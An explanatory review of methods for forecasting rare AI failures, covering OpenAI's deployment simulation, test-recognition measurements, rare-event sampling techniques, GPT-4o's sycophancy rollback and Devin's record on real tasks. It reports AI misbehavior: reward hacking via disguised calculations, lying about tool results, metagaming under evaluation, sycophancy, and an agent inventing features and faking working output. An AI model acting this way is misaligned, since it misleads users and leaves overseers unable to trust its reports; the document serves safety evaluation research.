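The team hadn't looked at the outcomes when it registered the April forecasts, but GPT-5.4 was already in use by then. After looking, the researchers found two mistakes. One had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. The other had made the simulation look better than it was, because GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts had been miscopied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues disclose all this and don't treat the final 0.047 as confirmation. Of the three sets of forecasts, only the March set came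 before release, and it didn't clearly beat either alternative.

They put more weight on the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold. In 8 of these, simulation came closer to the new rate than the previous rate did. But this grouping favors simulation, because the previous rate's error as a forecast equals the size of the change, so it is at least 1.5-fold for every category in the group. In the other nine categories, where the previous rate can't be far wrong, simulation came closer in only three. A developer about to release a model doesn't know which group a category will fall into.

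The better argument for simulation is that it can predict changes, which a no-change forecast can't. Across all the tracked categories, simulation correctly predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time. Its best result was for lying about tools, where the model misstates or invents a tool's output. GPT-5.2 did this 65 times per 100,000 answers, simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207. A threefold rise in a fairly common kind of dishonesty is worth knowing about before release. For fabricated facts, however, simulation forecast 127 per 100,000 and the real rate was 322, so the old rate of 268 would have been a much better forecast.

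### Calculator hacking

The largest miss was on what Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation while acting as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to get reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new form of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period. When they later simulated GPT-5.1's release using older conversations, their automated audit found it. Nobody had to anticipate the behavior or write a prompt to provoke it, which is an advantage over a list of known hard cases. But this was a retrospective test on one fairly common behavior, run by people who already knew it existed. They call the result limited evidence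 that the audit would catch other behaviors.

Simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, when the rate in fact more than tripled.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in simulation a second time, on prefixes from its own real conversations. Let A be the rate when the simulated GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's old conversations, B the rate when it answers GPT-5.4's own, and R the real rate. Then

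A/R = (A/B) × (B/R)

A/B is the error from changes in what people ask. B/R is the error from the simulation environment, since B and R use the same model and inputs and differ only in how the model is run. Either ratio can be above or below 1, so the two errors sometimes cancel.

With a perfect environment, the largest error in any of the 20 categories would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error there. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the simulation on different software from the live service, a problem they say they have since fixed. They haven't yet published a forecast for a later ChatGPT model that shows how much the fix helped.

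Using more recent conversations might also reduce the error from changing inputs. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on January 31, nearly six weeks before the GPT-5.4 sample began, and misbehavior rates typically varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. But OpenAI was updating the models' standing instructions during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

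### Simulating the tools an agent uses

Environment errors are a bigger problem for agents, which may call hundreds of tools in one task. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage developers want to forecast, so Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model.

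The model that imitated the tools could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. The researchers then showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one in random order and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would give.

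OpenAI used only sessions for which it had the complete code, so the result may not extend to messier work. A tool response can also be convincing but wrong in a way that matters. As a further check, OpenAI compared simulated GPT-5.4 sessions with real ones and found that the misalignment rates were about the same, within error bars.

### Can models tell that they are being tested?

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. This has already happened to some extent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of alignment evaluations. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task is overseen or graded.

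Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They gave a separate copy of the model a finished conversation and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the answering model's written reasoning for metagaming and for statements that someone was testing its alignment.

| Source | Judged to be a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
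|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (fixing software) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The simulated conversations were far closer to real ones than any of the purpose-built tests were. The model identified those tests largely from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for homework help.

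GPT-5.2 could identify almost every AIME problem as a test when asked, but it seldom reasoned about oversight while solving one. The 26.80% rate for scheming tests is an average across tests that varied widely. One of the fifteen supplied more than half of the samples and had a rate of 43.68%, while eight others had no mentions.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, a news report on the study, slightly overstates the evidence when it says that the model doesn't realize it is being tested. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to pick out tests in general, not to tell simulated chats from real ones. In this experiment, GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations. A new model continuing an older model's conversation might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

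Test recognition probably doesn't explain why Challenging Prompts predicted badly. Those prompts also came from real traffic, so they should lack most of the obvious cues that they are tests. A more likely reason is that they were selected to be hard.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers who can't read ChatGPT's logs can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that the Tulu 3 team also used for training. Its creators gathered it in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their conversations. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last answer in each.

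Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but not accurate enough for many people to base a decision on.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the experiment to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Rewriting WildChat's answers with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations were two to three years old. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Rates ranged over four orders of magnitude across the categories, so the forecasts can separate common failures from very rare ones, but they aren't precise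 enough to show whether a problem has doubled.

WildChat's errors were largest in the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with the 3.6-fold average error they report for all eight misalignment categories, which include those six, so the two figures must come from different kinds of average. Some weakness in these categories would be unsurprising, because about two thirds of the conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

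Outsiders also usually can't see a model's raw reasoning, because companies don't usually publish it. Without it, a grader may be unable to tell whether a model knew a claim was false. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, and accuracy fell much more on whether the model had concealed its uncertainty.

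Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings of these eleven were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs high-stakes behavior, or that Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on ordinary failures such as poor refusals and made-up facts. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Under either one, the two methods could rank the models correctly and still be far off on how often each model fails.

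They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was OpenAI's o3, which might have the same bias. Because WildChat is popular, some models may also have been trained on it, and they might do better on these conversations than on new ones.

### The detection floor and other limits

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. That limit is optimistic for a sample of 200,000, about the size of the earlier deployments' samples, because a behavior with exactly that rate has a 37% chance of never appearing in it. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 600,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

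The lowest rate an audit can detect is higher for a new kind of misbehavior, because one strange answer among hundreds of thousands is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would always notice a new kind if it occurred at least ten times. The audit found none in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, which under that assumption rules out new kinds with a rate above 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. At a million answers a day, a failure just below that rate would still happen nearly 30 times daily. The assumption itself is also largely untested.

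A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for such cases, which means oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling.

More computing power can make rarer behaviors measurable, but it can't supply requests that nobody has made yet. If a new model can book flights or run for hours unattended, people will ask for things that appear nowhere in the old logs. The error from changing inputs was small between successive versions of GPT-5, but people probably used those versions in much the same way. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming it would stay small after a big change in what a model can do.

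Grader error is harder to see, because the same graders produce the forecast and the outcome. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 50,000, it adds 2 cases per 100,000 to both rates. They would still agree, but nearly half of GPT-5.4's measured rate for extremist content, 4.6 per 100,000, would be false alarms. Graders do make such mistakes. The GPT-5.5 system card reports a score of 0.868 on the Challenging Prompts for hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. For misalignment, the graders also rely on the model's reasoning, so a future model that reasons less openly could appear to improve without behaving any better.

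OpenAI's staff designed the method, ran it on the company's own models and private logs, graded the answers with one of its models and reported the results. The researchers registered their forecasts in advance, which made it harder to present a failure as a success, and they published the failures. OpenAI has kept using the method, and its system card for GPT-5.6 includes forecasts of misaligned behavior based on both ChatGPT traffic and internal use. But no independent replication appears to have been published. Another AI company could attempt one with its own logs. Researchers outside the companies could generate forecasts from WildChat, but they would need a developer to tell them the real rates.

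## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because it occurs in only a few of the rollouts from a given prompt. Suppose assistants A and B each fail in one of every 10,000 rollouts on average. A always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest, while B has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in every rollout, whatever the prompt. A tester who takes 100 rollouts from each of 100 random prompts has a 63% chance of seeing B fail but only a 1% chance of seeing A fail. With one rollout from each of 10,000 random prompts, the tester has a 63% chance of seeing each assistant fail.

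The more reliable a model is, the more answers it takes to observe a failure. By the rule of three, it takes 300,000 answers without a failure to support a claim of 99.999% reliability, the level Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) aim to measure in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. Some researchers try to reduce the number of answers needed by sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Others extrapolate from cases that are common enough to measure.

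### Stratified sampling when the weak slice is known

If testers can recognize a weak slice, they can test it more heavily and then weight each slice's failure rate by its true share of conversations. The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, from 1,000 tests of the invented assistant, which fails in 20% of unusual conversations and 0.1% of the rest. Unusual conversations make up 1% of the total. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.

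| How testers choose the conversations | Unusual conversations tested | Standard error, unusual slice | Standard error, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 10 | 12.6 | 0.17 |
| Half from each slice | 500 | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| Best split for the overall rate | 113 | 3.8 | 0.11 |

An equal split makes the estimate for the unusual slice seven times as precise but hardly improves the overall estimate. The unusual slice has a weight of only 0.01, so an error of 12.6 points there contributes 0.13 points of error to the overall estimate. The equal split cuts that contribution to 0.02 points, but it also roughly halves the number of ordinary conversations tested, which raises their contribution from 0.10 to 0.14 points. In 500 ordinary conversations, there is a 61% chance of seeing no failures.

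The best split for estimating the overall failure rate puts about 11% of the tests in the unusual slice. Testers would need a rough idea of both slices' failure rates beforehand to find this split.

Reweighting multiplies each test result by the input's share of real use divided by its share of the test, so it cannot account for inputs that have no chance of entering the test. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 includes an attached spreadsheet, and the assistant fails on half of those. These failures add about 0.05 percentage points to the true failure rate. OpenAI's deployment simulation excluded conversations with attached files, so a larger sample from the same source would still miss these failures and would only make the estimate for other conversations more precise. Testers would have to get conversations with attached files from another source.

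### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Often nobody knows which slice is weak. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) look for signs of failures that haven't happened yet by using each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given behavior. A model may refuse two prompts every time in a small test, even if one has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance. If testers can measure these probabilities, they can see how quickly the highest ones rise as they add more prompts.

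The method has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of prompts, such as 1,000, from the distribution expected in use, and estimate each one's elicitation probability p.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of prompts that score at least as high, from 1/1,000 for the top score to 10/1,000 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
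5. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert ψ back to a probability.

(The paper prints b with the opposite sign in the last formula, apparently a misprint.)

The double logarithm in step 2 maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so the forecast probability can never exceed 1. The straight line in step 4 comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which produces a straight line.

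In terms of probabilities, the line means that each tenfold increase in n divides −log p by a constant, which is 10^(1/a) when the logarithms are base 10.

Suppose the line gives a highest elicitation probability of one in a million for 1,000 prompts, so −log p is 6. With a slope of −6, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log p by 10^(−1/6), or 0.68. Three such increases, from 1,000 prompts to a million, reduce it to 1.9. The forecast for the highest probability among a million prompts is therefore 10^(−1.9), or 1.3%.

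The next table repeats the calculation with slopes a third smaller and a third larger. All three lines agree at 1,000 prompts.

| Number of prompts | Slope −4 | Slope −6 | Slope −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.008% | 0.003% |
| 100,000 | 1.3% | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

At a million prompts, the highest forecast is almost 30 times the lowest. The forecasts differ even more in how many prompts would fail at least half the time: about one in 160 million with a slope of −4, compared with one in 63 billion with a slope of −6. A slope fitted to ten points can easily be off by a third, even when the true tail is straight.

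### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared the forecasts with results for much larger sets. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which a model can calculate without generating any text.

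They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts mostly determine the fit. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, fit to top ten scores | Average error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
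| Share of prompts above a threshold, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The fit to the top ten scores beat the baseline in every row, but its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Larger tests helped, with 86% of forecasts falling within a factor of ten when 900 prompts were used to forecast 90,000.

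The direction of the errors also matters because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The new method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment closer to real use. They sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted how many contained useful instructions. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, or 17 percentage points. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would produce useful instructions more than half the time.

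In another experiment, they tested whether any of 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. Their estimates of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. On scores averaged over groups of ten questions, their method and the baseline did about equally well.

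None of these experiments went beyond a few hundred thousand prompts, because checking a forecast for a billion would require a billion prompts. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source. This kind of forecast can account for an increase in the number of prompts, but not for new kinds of prompts.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyzes when these forecasts go wrong. Fitting a line to the top ten scores tends to make them somewhat too high, which is the safer direction. They can be dangerously low when the test misses a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses an attack that succeeds half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including no such attacks, in which case the ten highest scores would all come from other prompts. A million prompts in use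 would include about ten of these attacks.

Their remedy is to change the model so that the forecast works. At each training step, they split a pool of prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set. They use the small set to forecast the highest risks in the large one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. In early attempts, models often became more predictable by getting worse on many prompts, so Schwarzer and Niekum blocked any part of an update that would raise the risk on a prompt.

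They tried this on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with a secret one-token password in its instructions. Most prompts used hand-written tricks to extract the password. A few contained text optimized by computer to break the model, and these were so rare that the test set almost never had one while the deployment set almost always did. Their training cut the squared error of the worst-case forecast about 60-fold, so the error itself shrank about eightfold. SFT on the same prompts cut the squared error less than 20-fold. Both kinds of training made leaks extremely unlikely, but SFT changed the model's behavior on ordinary WildChat conversations over 100 times as much by their measure.

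The results were less clear in a second experiment, where a program had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The new training reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, compared with 15-fold for ordinary training. After a simple correction to each forecast, the reductions were 52-fold for the new training and 26-fold for ordinary training.

The held-out tests used new passwords but the same kinds of attack as in training, so the experiments don't show that the method helps with a kind of attack missing from the training pool, which is the usual problem with rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum call both experiments proofs of concept. The improvement was smaller with an 8-billion-parameter model, mainly because the forecasts were already better.

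### Importance sampling for rare answers

For rare failures among repeated answers to one prompt, testers can sample from a less safe version of the model and correct for the difference. If the less safe model gives k answers, x_1 to x_k, the estimated probability that the original model fails is

(1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the answer's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the less safe one. This method, called importance sampling, gives the true probability on average, provided that the less safe model can produce every harmful answer the original can.

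Suppose the only harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.2 under the less safe one. Out of 500 answers from the less safe model, about 100 will be harmful. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

In this ideal case, importance sampling needs about 1/2,500 as many samples for the same precision. Real savings are much smaller because a model can give many different harmful answers, and their weights vary. If the less safe model almost never gives one of the original model's more likely harmful answers, that answer will be missing from most sets of samples and have a very large weight in the rest. The estimate will then almost always be too low, even though it is correct on average.

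An early application to language models was *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. They estimated how often prompts from a precisely defined distribution would make a particular token the model's most likely next token, so they were studying rare prompts rather than repeated answers. Importance sampling performed best among the methods they tested.

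### A saving of 10 to 20 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to full answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first showed how much harmful behavior a test can miss if it checks only one answer per request. Using 313 plainly harmful requests, they compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 random rollouts. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one rollout was harmful for 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

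Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic judge makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests.

They built the less safe model with activation steering. They measured the average difference between the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added that difference to its activity as it generated an answer. Steering too strongly makes the two models so different that the weights become erratic. To limit this, they also mixed the steered model's token probabilities with the original's and switched to the original model after a certain number of tokens. They chose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

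With 1,000 samples per request, the results generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 samples of the original model. Angell and colleagues say the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. They left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, so the comparison doesn't test much smaller estimates, such as one of 5 in a trillion for Microsoft's Phi-4.

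A precise estimate for one prompt may not hold for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to break the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in 8 million to 28%.

They then used the estimates to predict the worst case among new prompts. If a share F of prompts have a failure probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds it is 1 − F^n. Predictions based on 30% of the reworded requests closely matched the results on the other 70%. That test was fairly easy, though, because the random split put versions of the same requests in both groups.

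### A claim of 30 times fewer rollouts

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe model, but they extrapolate instead of reweighting. They combine the two models' logits, the raw scores for each possible next token:

combined logits = α × original + (1 − α) × less safe

At α = 1 the mixture is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the less safe one. They found that once the mixture complies with a harmful request less than 50% of the time, the logarithm of its compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. Suppose the mixture complies 30% of the time at α = 0.4 and 3% at α = 0.6. Each increase of 0.2 then divides the rate by ten, so the forecast for the original model, at α = 1, is 0.03%.

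Pernice and Aranguri's method could match direct sampling at sorting prompts with up to 30 times fewer rollouts. The prompts were requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused in all of 100 rollouts, and the task was to separate those that succeeded at least once in 100,000 rollouts from those that never did. A method can do this well even if every probability it gives is ten times too high, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 10 to 20 times reported by Angell and colleagues.

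Their method also beat importance sampling in this test. But their version of importance sampling drew samples from a model with its refusals removed, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues had used to stabilize the weights. The experiment covered only one small model, and Pernice and Aranguri say the straight line may not appear in other settings.

A comment on their post describes how the two models might fail differently. Suppose the original model calls a user a numbskull once in a million answers and a buffoon once in 100,000, while the less safe model often says "numbskull" but hardly ever "buffoon". As α falls, only "numbskull" becomes more common, so the forecast would be about one insult in a million answers, when the true rate is eleven in a million.

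### Sampling rare answers from the model itself

Testers may not have a suitable less safe model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted a technique from physics that needs only the original model and a score for each answer. It starts with one answer, cuts it at some point and lets the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version in a way that makes an answer's probability proportional to

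(original probability) × e^(s × score)

Setting s = 1 multiplies the ratio of answers that score 10 to answers that score 5 by about 148. The researchers repeated this for a range of values of s and combined the results to recover the original probabilities.

Dorman and colleagues tested the new technique on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. They gave direct sampling and the new technique about 400 million tokens each. Direct sampling found few or no examples in the tails, while the new technique estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller, with narrower margins of error relative to the estimates. But doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates for the rarest text by nearly 100%, so the researchers trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

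The samples also showed what the rare failures looked like. Some of the hardest texts were long repetitions of the syllable "ru", and once a repetition had begun, the model assigned quite a high probability to its continuing. An analyst who had only the failure rate wouldn't have known to filter for repetition.

Readability suits this technique because the score rises gradually. If a judge only labels answers harmful or harmless, nearly every answer gets the same score, so the scores can't guide the search toward harmful answers. Dorman and colleagues suggest a substitute score that varies more smoothly, such as one from a reward model.

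Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also sample only from the original model, but while answers are being written, they periodically give more of the sampling budget to partial answers that look likely to end in the failure. They report that this was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on safety tasks, including with large modern models.

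### Reaching rare prompts in stages with RARETRAP

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, which searches for rare prompts in a similar way. RARETRAP needs a graded measure of severity, such as answer length, but no access to the model's internals. The researchers looked for two wasteful behaviors: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition.

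The method first needs a way to draw random prompts. It generates 200 random numbers and uses a small second model's representation of its vocabulary to convert them into 40 tokens of text. It then proceeds in levels:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts and record how severe each response is.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe responses. The least severe of these sets the threshold for the next level.
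3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts' underlying numbers. Accept a change only if the response still meets the threshold, and continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the prompts cause the target behavior.

Each completed level multiplies the probability by 0.1. For Qwen3-14B, the threshold rose from 330 tokens to 562, and then 39.4% of the third set of prompts produced at least 20,000 tokens. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394, or 0.39%, after 2,800 tests. (Later levels need only 900 new tests because they keep 100 prompts from the level before.)

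Direct sampling can still find failures that occur at a rate of 0.39%, since 2,800 random prompts would produce about 11. RARETRAP's advantage over direct sampling grows as failures get rarer. Using 3,700 tests, it estimated a 0.023% chance that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a medium reasoning setting, would give an answer of at least 6,000 tokens. The same number of random prompts would produce, on average, fewer than one such answer.

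Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases, two for length and two for repetition. In all four, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within direct sampling's 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by these comparisons and say that much smaller estimates remain unvalidated. Ties can bias the result, for example when many responses have exactly the same length.

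The estimates depend heavily on how the method draws its prompts. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 wrote 20,000 tokens or more in response to 54.5% of prompts drawn using its own vocabulary representation, compared with 0.93% of those drawn using Qwen3-0.6B's. Doubling the prompt length to 80 tokens lowered Qwen3-14B's estimate from 0.39% to 0.086%.

Eshra and colleagues therefore present the numbers as a controlled way to compare models, not as failure rates in real use. The prompts are strange enough that the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Choosing 40 tokens this way has practically no chance of producing a sensible question about a German lab report, however many levels the search goes through.

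## Failures observed after release

To estimate how often a rare failure occurs, someone must first decide what counts as one. OpenAI hadn't done that for flattery when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, and it began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered users too much.

### GPT-4o's sycophancy update

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

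OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose someone asks for an opinion of a bad business plan. The primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer leads by

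(1 − w) × 1 − w × 3 = 1 − 4w

The frank answer scores 0.2 points higher than the flattering one at w = 0.2 but 0.2 points lower at w = 0.3, where training favors flattery on every prompt with a similar trade-off. OpenAI did not disclose its actual weights.

Before release, OpenAI's tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy either, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the model based on the user results and later called this the wrong decision.

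In this case, OpenAI failed to test for sycophancy, which wasn't confined to rare inputs. People share plans, poems and grievances with chatbots every day, and a chatbot can respond to any of these with flattery. If one answer in 20 had been noticeably sycophantic, a random sample of 100 would have had a 99.4% chance of including at least one. OpenAI needed a grader that counted sycophancy more than it needed additional conversations.

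A bigger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. The test OpenAI ran measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that training had just started to reward, so it shared the training signal's bias. More users would only have shown more precisely how much people enjoyed the answers. Clicks also record immediate reactions, and *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

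OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the model's sycophancy clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people to the update.

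Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let problems with personality, reliability or honesty block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It said it would refine its training techniques to steer models away from sycophancy, but it didn't describe any new training data. Sycophancy tests will catch a repeat of this failure, but not a new behavior that nobody has thought to measure. Deployment simulation, which includes an automated search for unlisted kinds of misbehavior, is partly an attempt to find such behaviors.

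### Devin's demonstrations and twenty real tasks

Users discovered GPT-4o's problem in days, but buyers of a coding agent may need weeks to find out what it can do. The startup Cognition launched a coding agent called Devin in March 2024. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented a series of successes in which Devin built and deployed a website for the Game of Life, fixed bugs in an open-source book on competitive programming, and completed a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork.

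The same announcement included a benchmark result. Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects. This was a large advance on the previous best of 1.96%, but Devin still failed on about six issues in seven. Someone who watched only the videos could not have known this failure rate, because presenters choose which examples to show.

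Software developer Carl Brown disputed the Upwork demonstration. He did the job by hand in 36 minutes and argued that Devin had spent six hours failing to do it, according to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*.

A team at the research company Answer.AI then spent a month using Devin for its own work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) lists all 20 tasks the team attempted, of which 14 failed, 3 succeeded and 3 were inconclusive. Devin succeeded at the first two tasks, which were copying data from a Notion database into Google Sheets and building a tracker for the positions of planets. Encouraged, the team gave it 18 more tasks, of which only one succeeded.

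If three successes had fallen at random among 20 tasks, the chance of the first two tasks both succeeding would be only 1.6%, so the early tasks were probably easier. But the team couldn't find a pattern that predicted which tasks would work, and some that resembled the early successes failed. Devin once spent over a day on a deployment that the hosting service doesn't support, inventing features along the way. Another time, it produced a visual theme that appeared to work until someone tried to change it and found that it did nothing.

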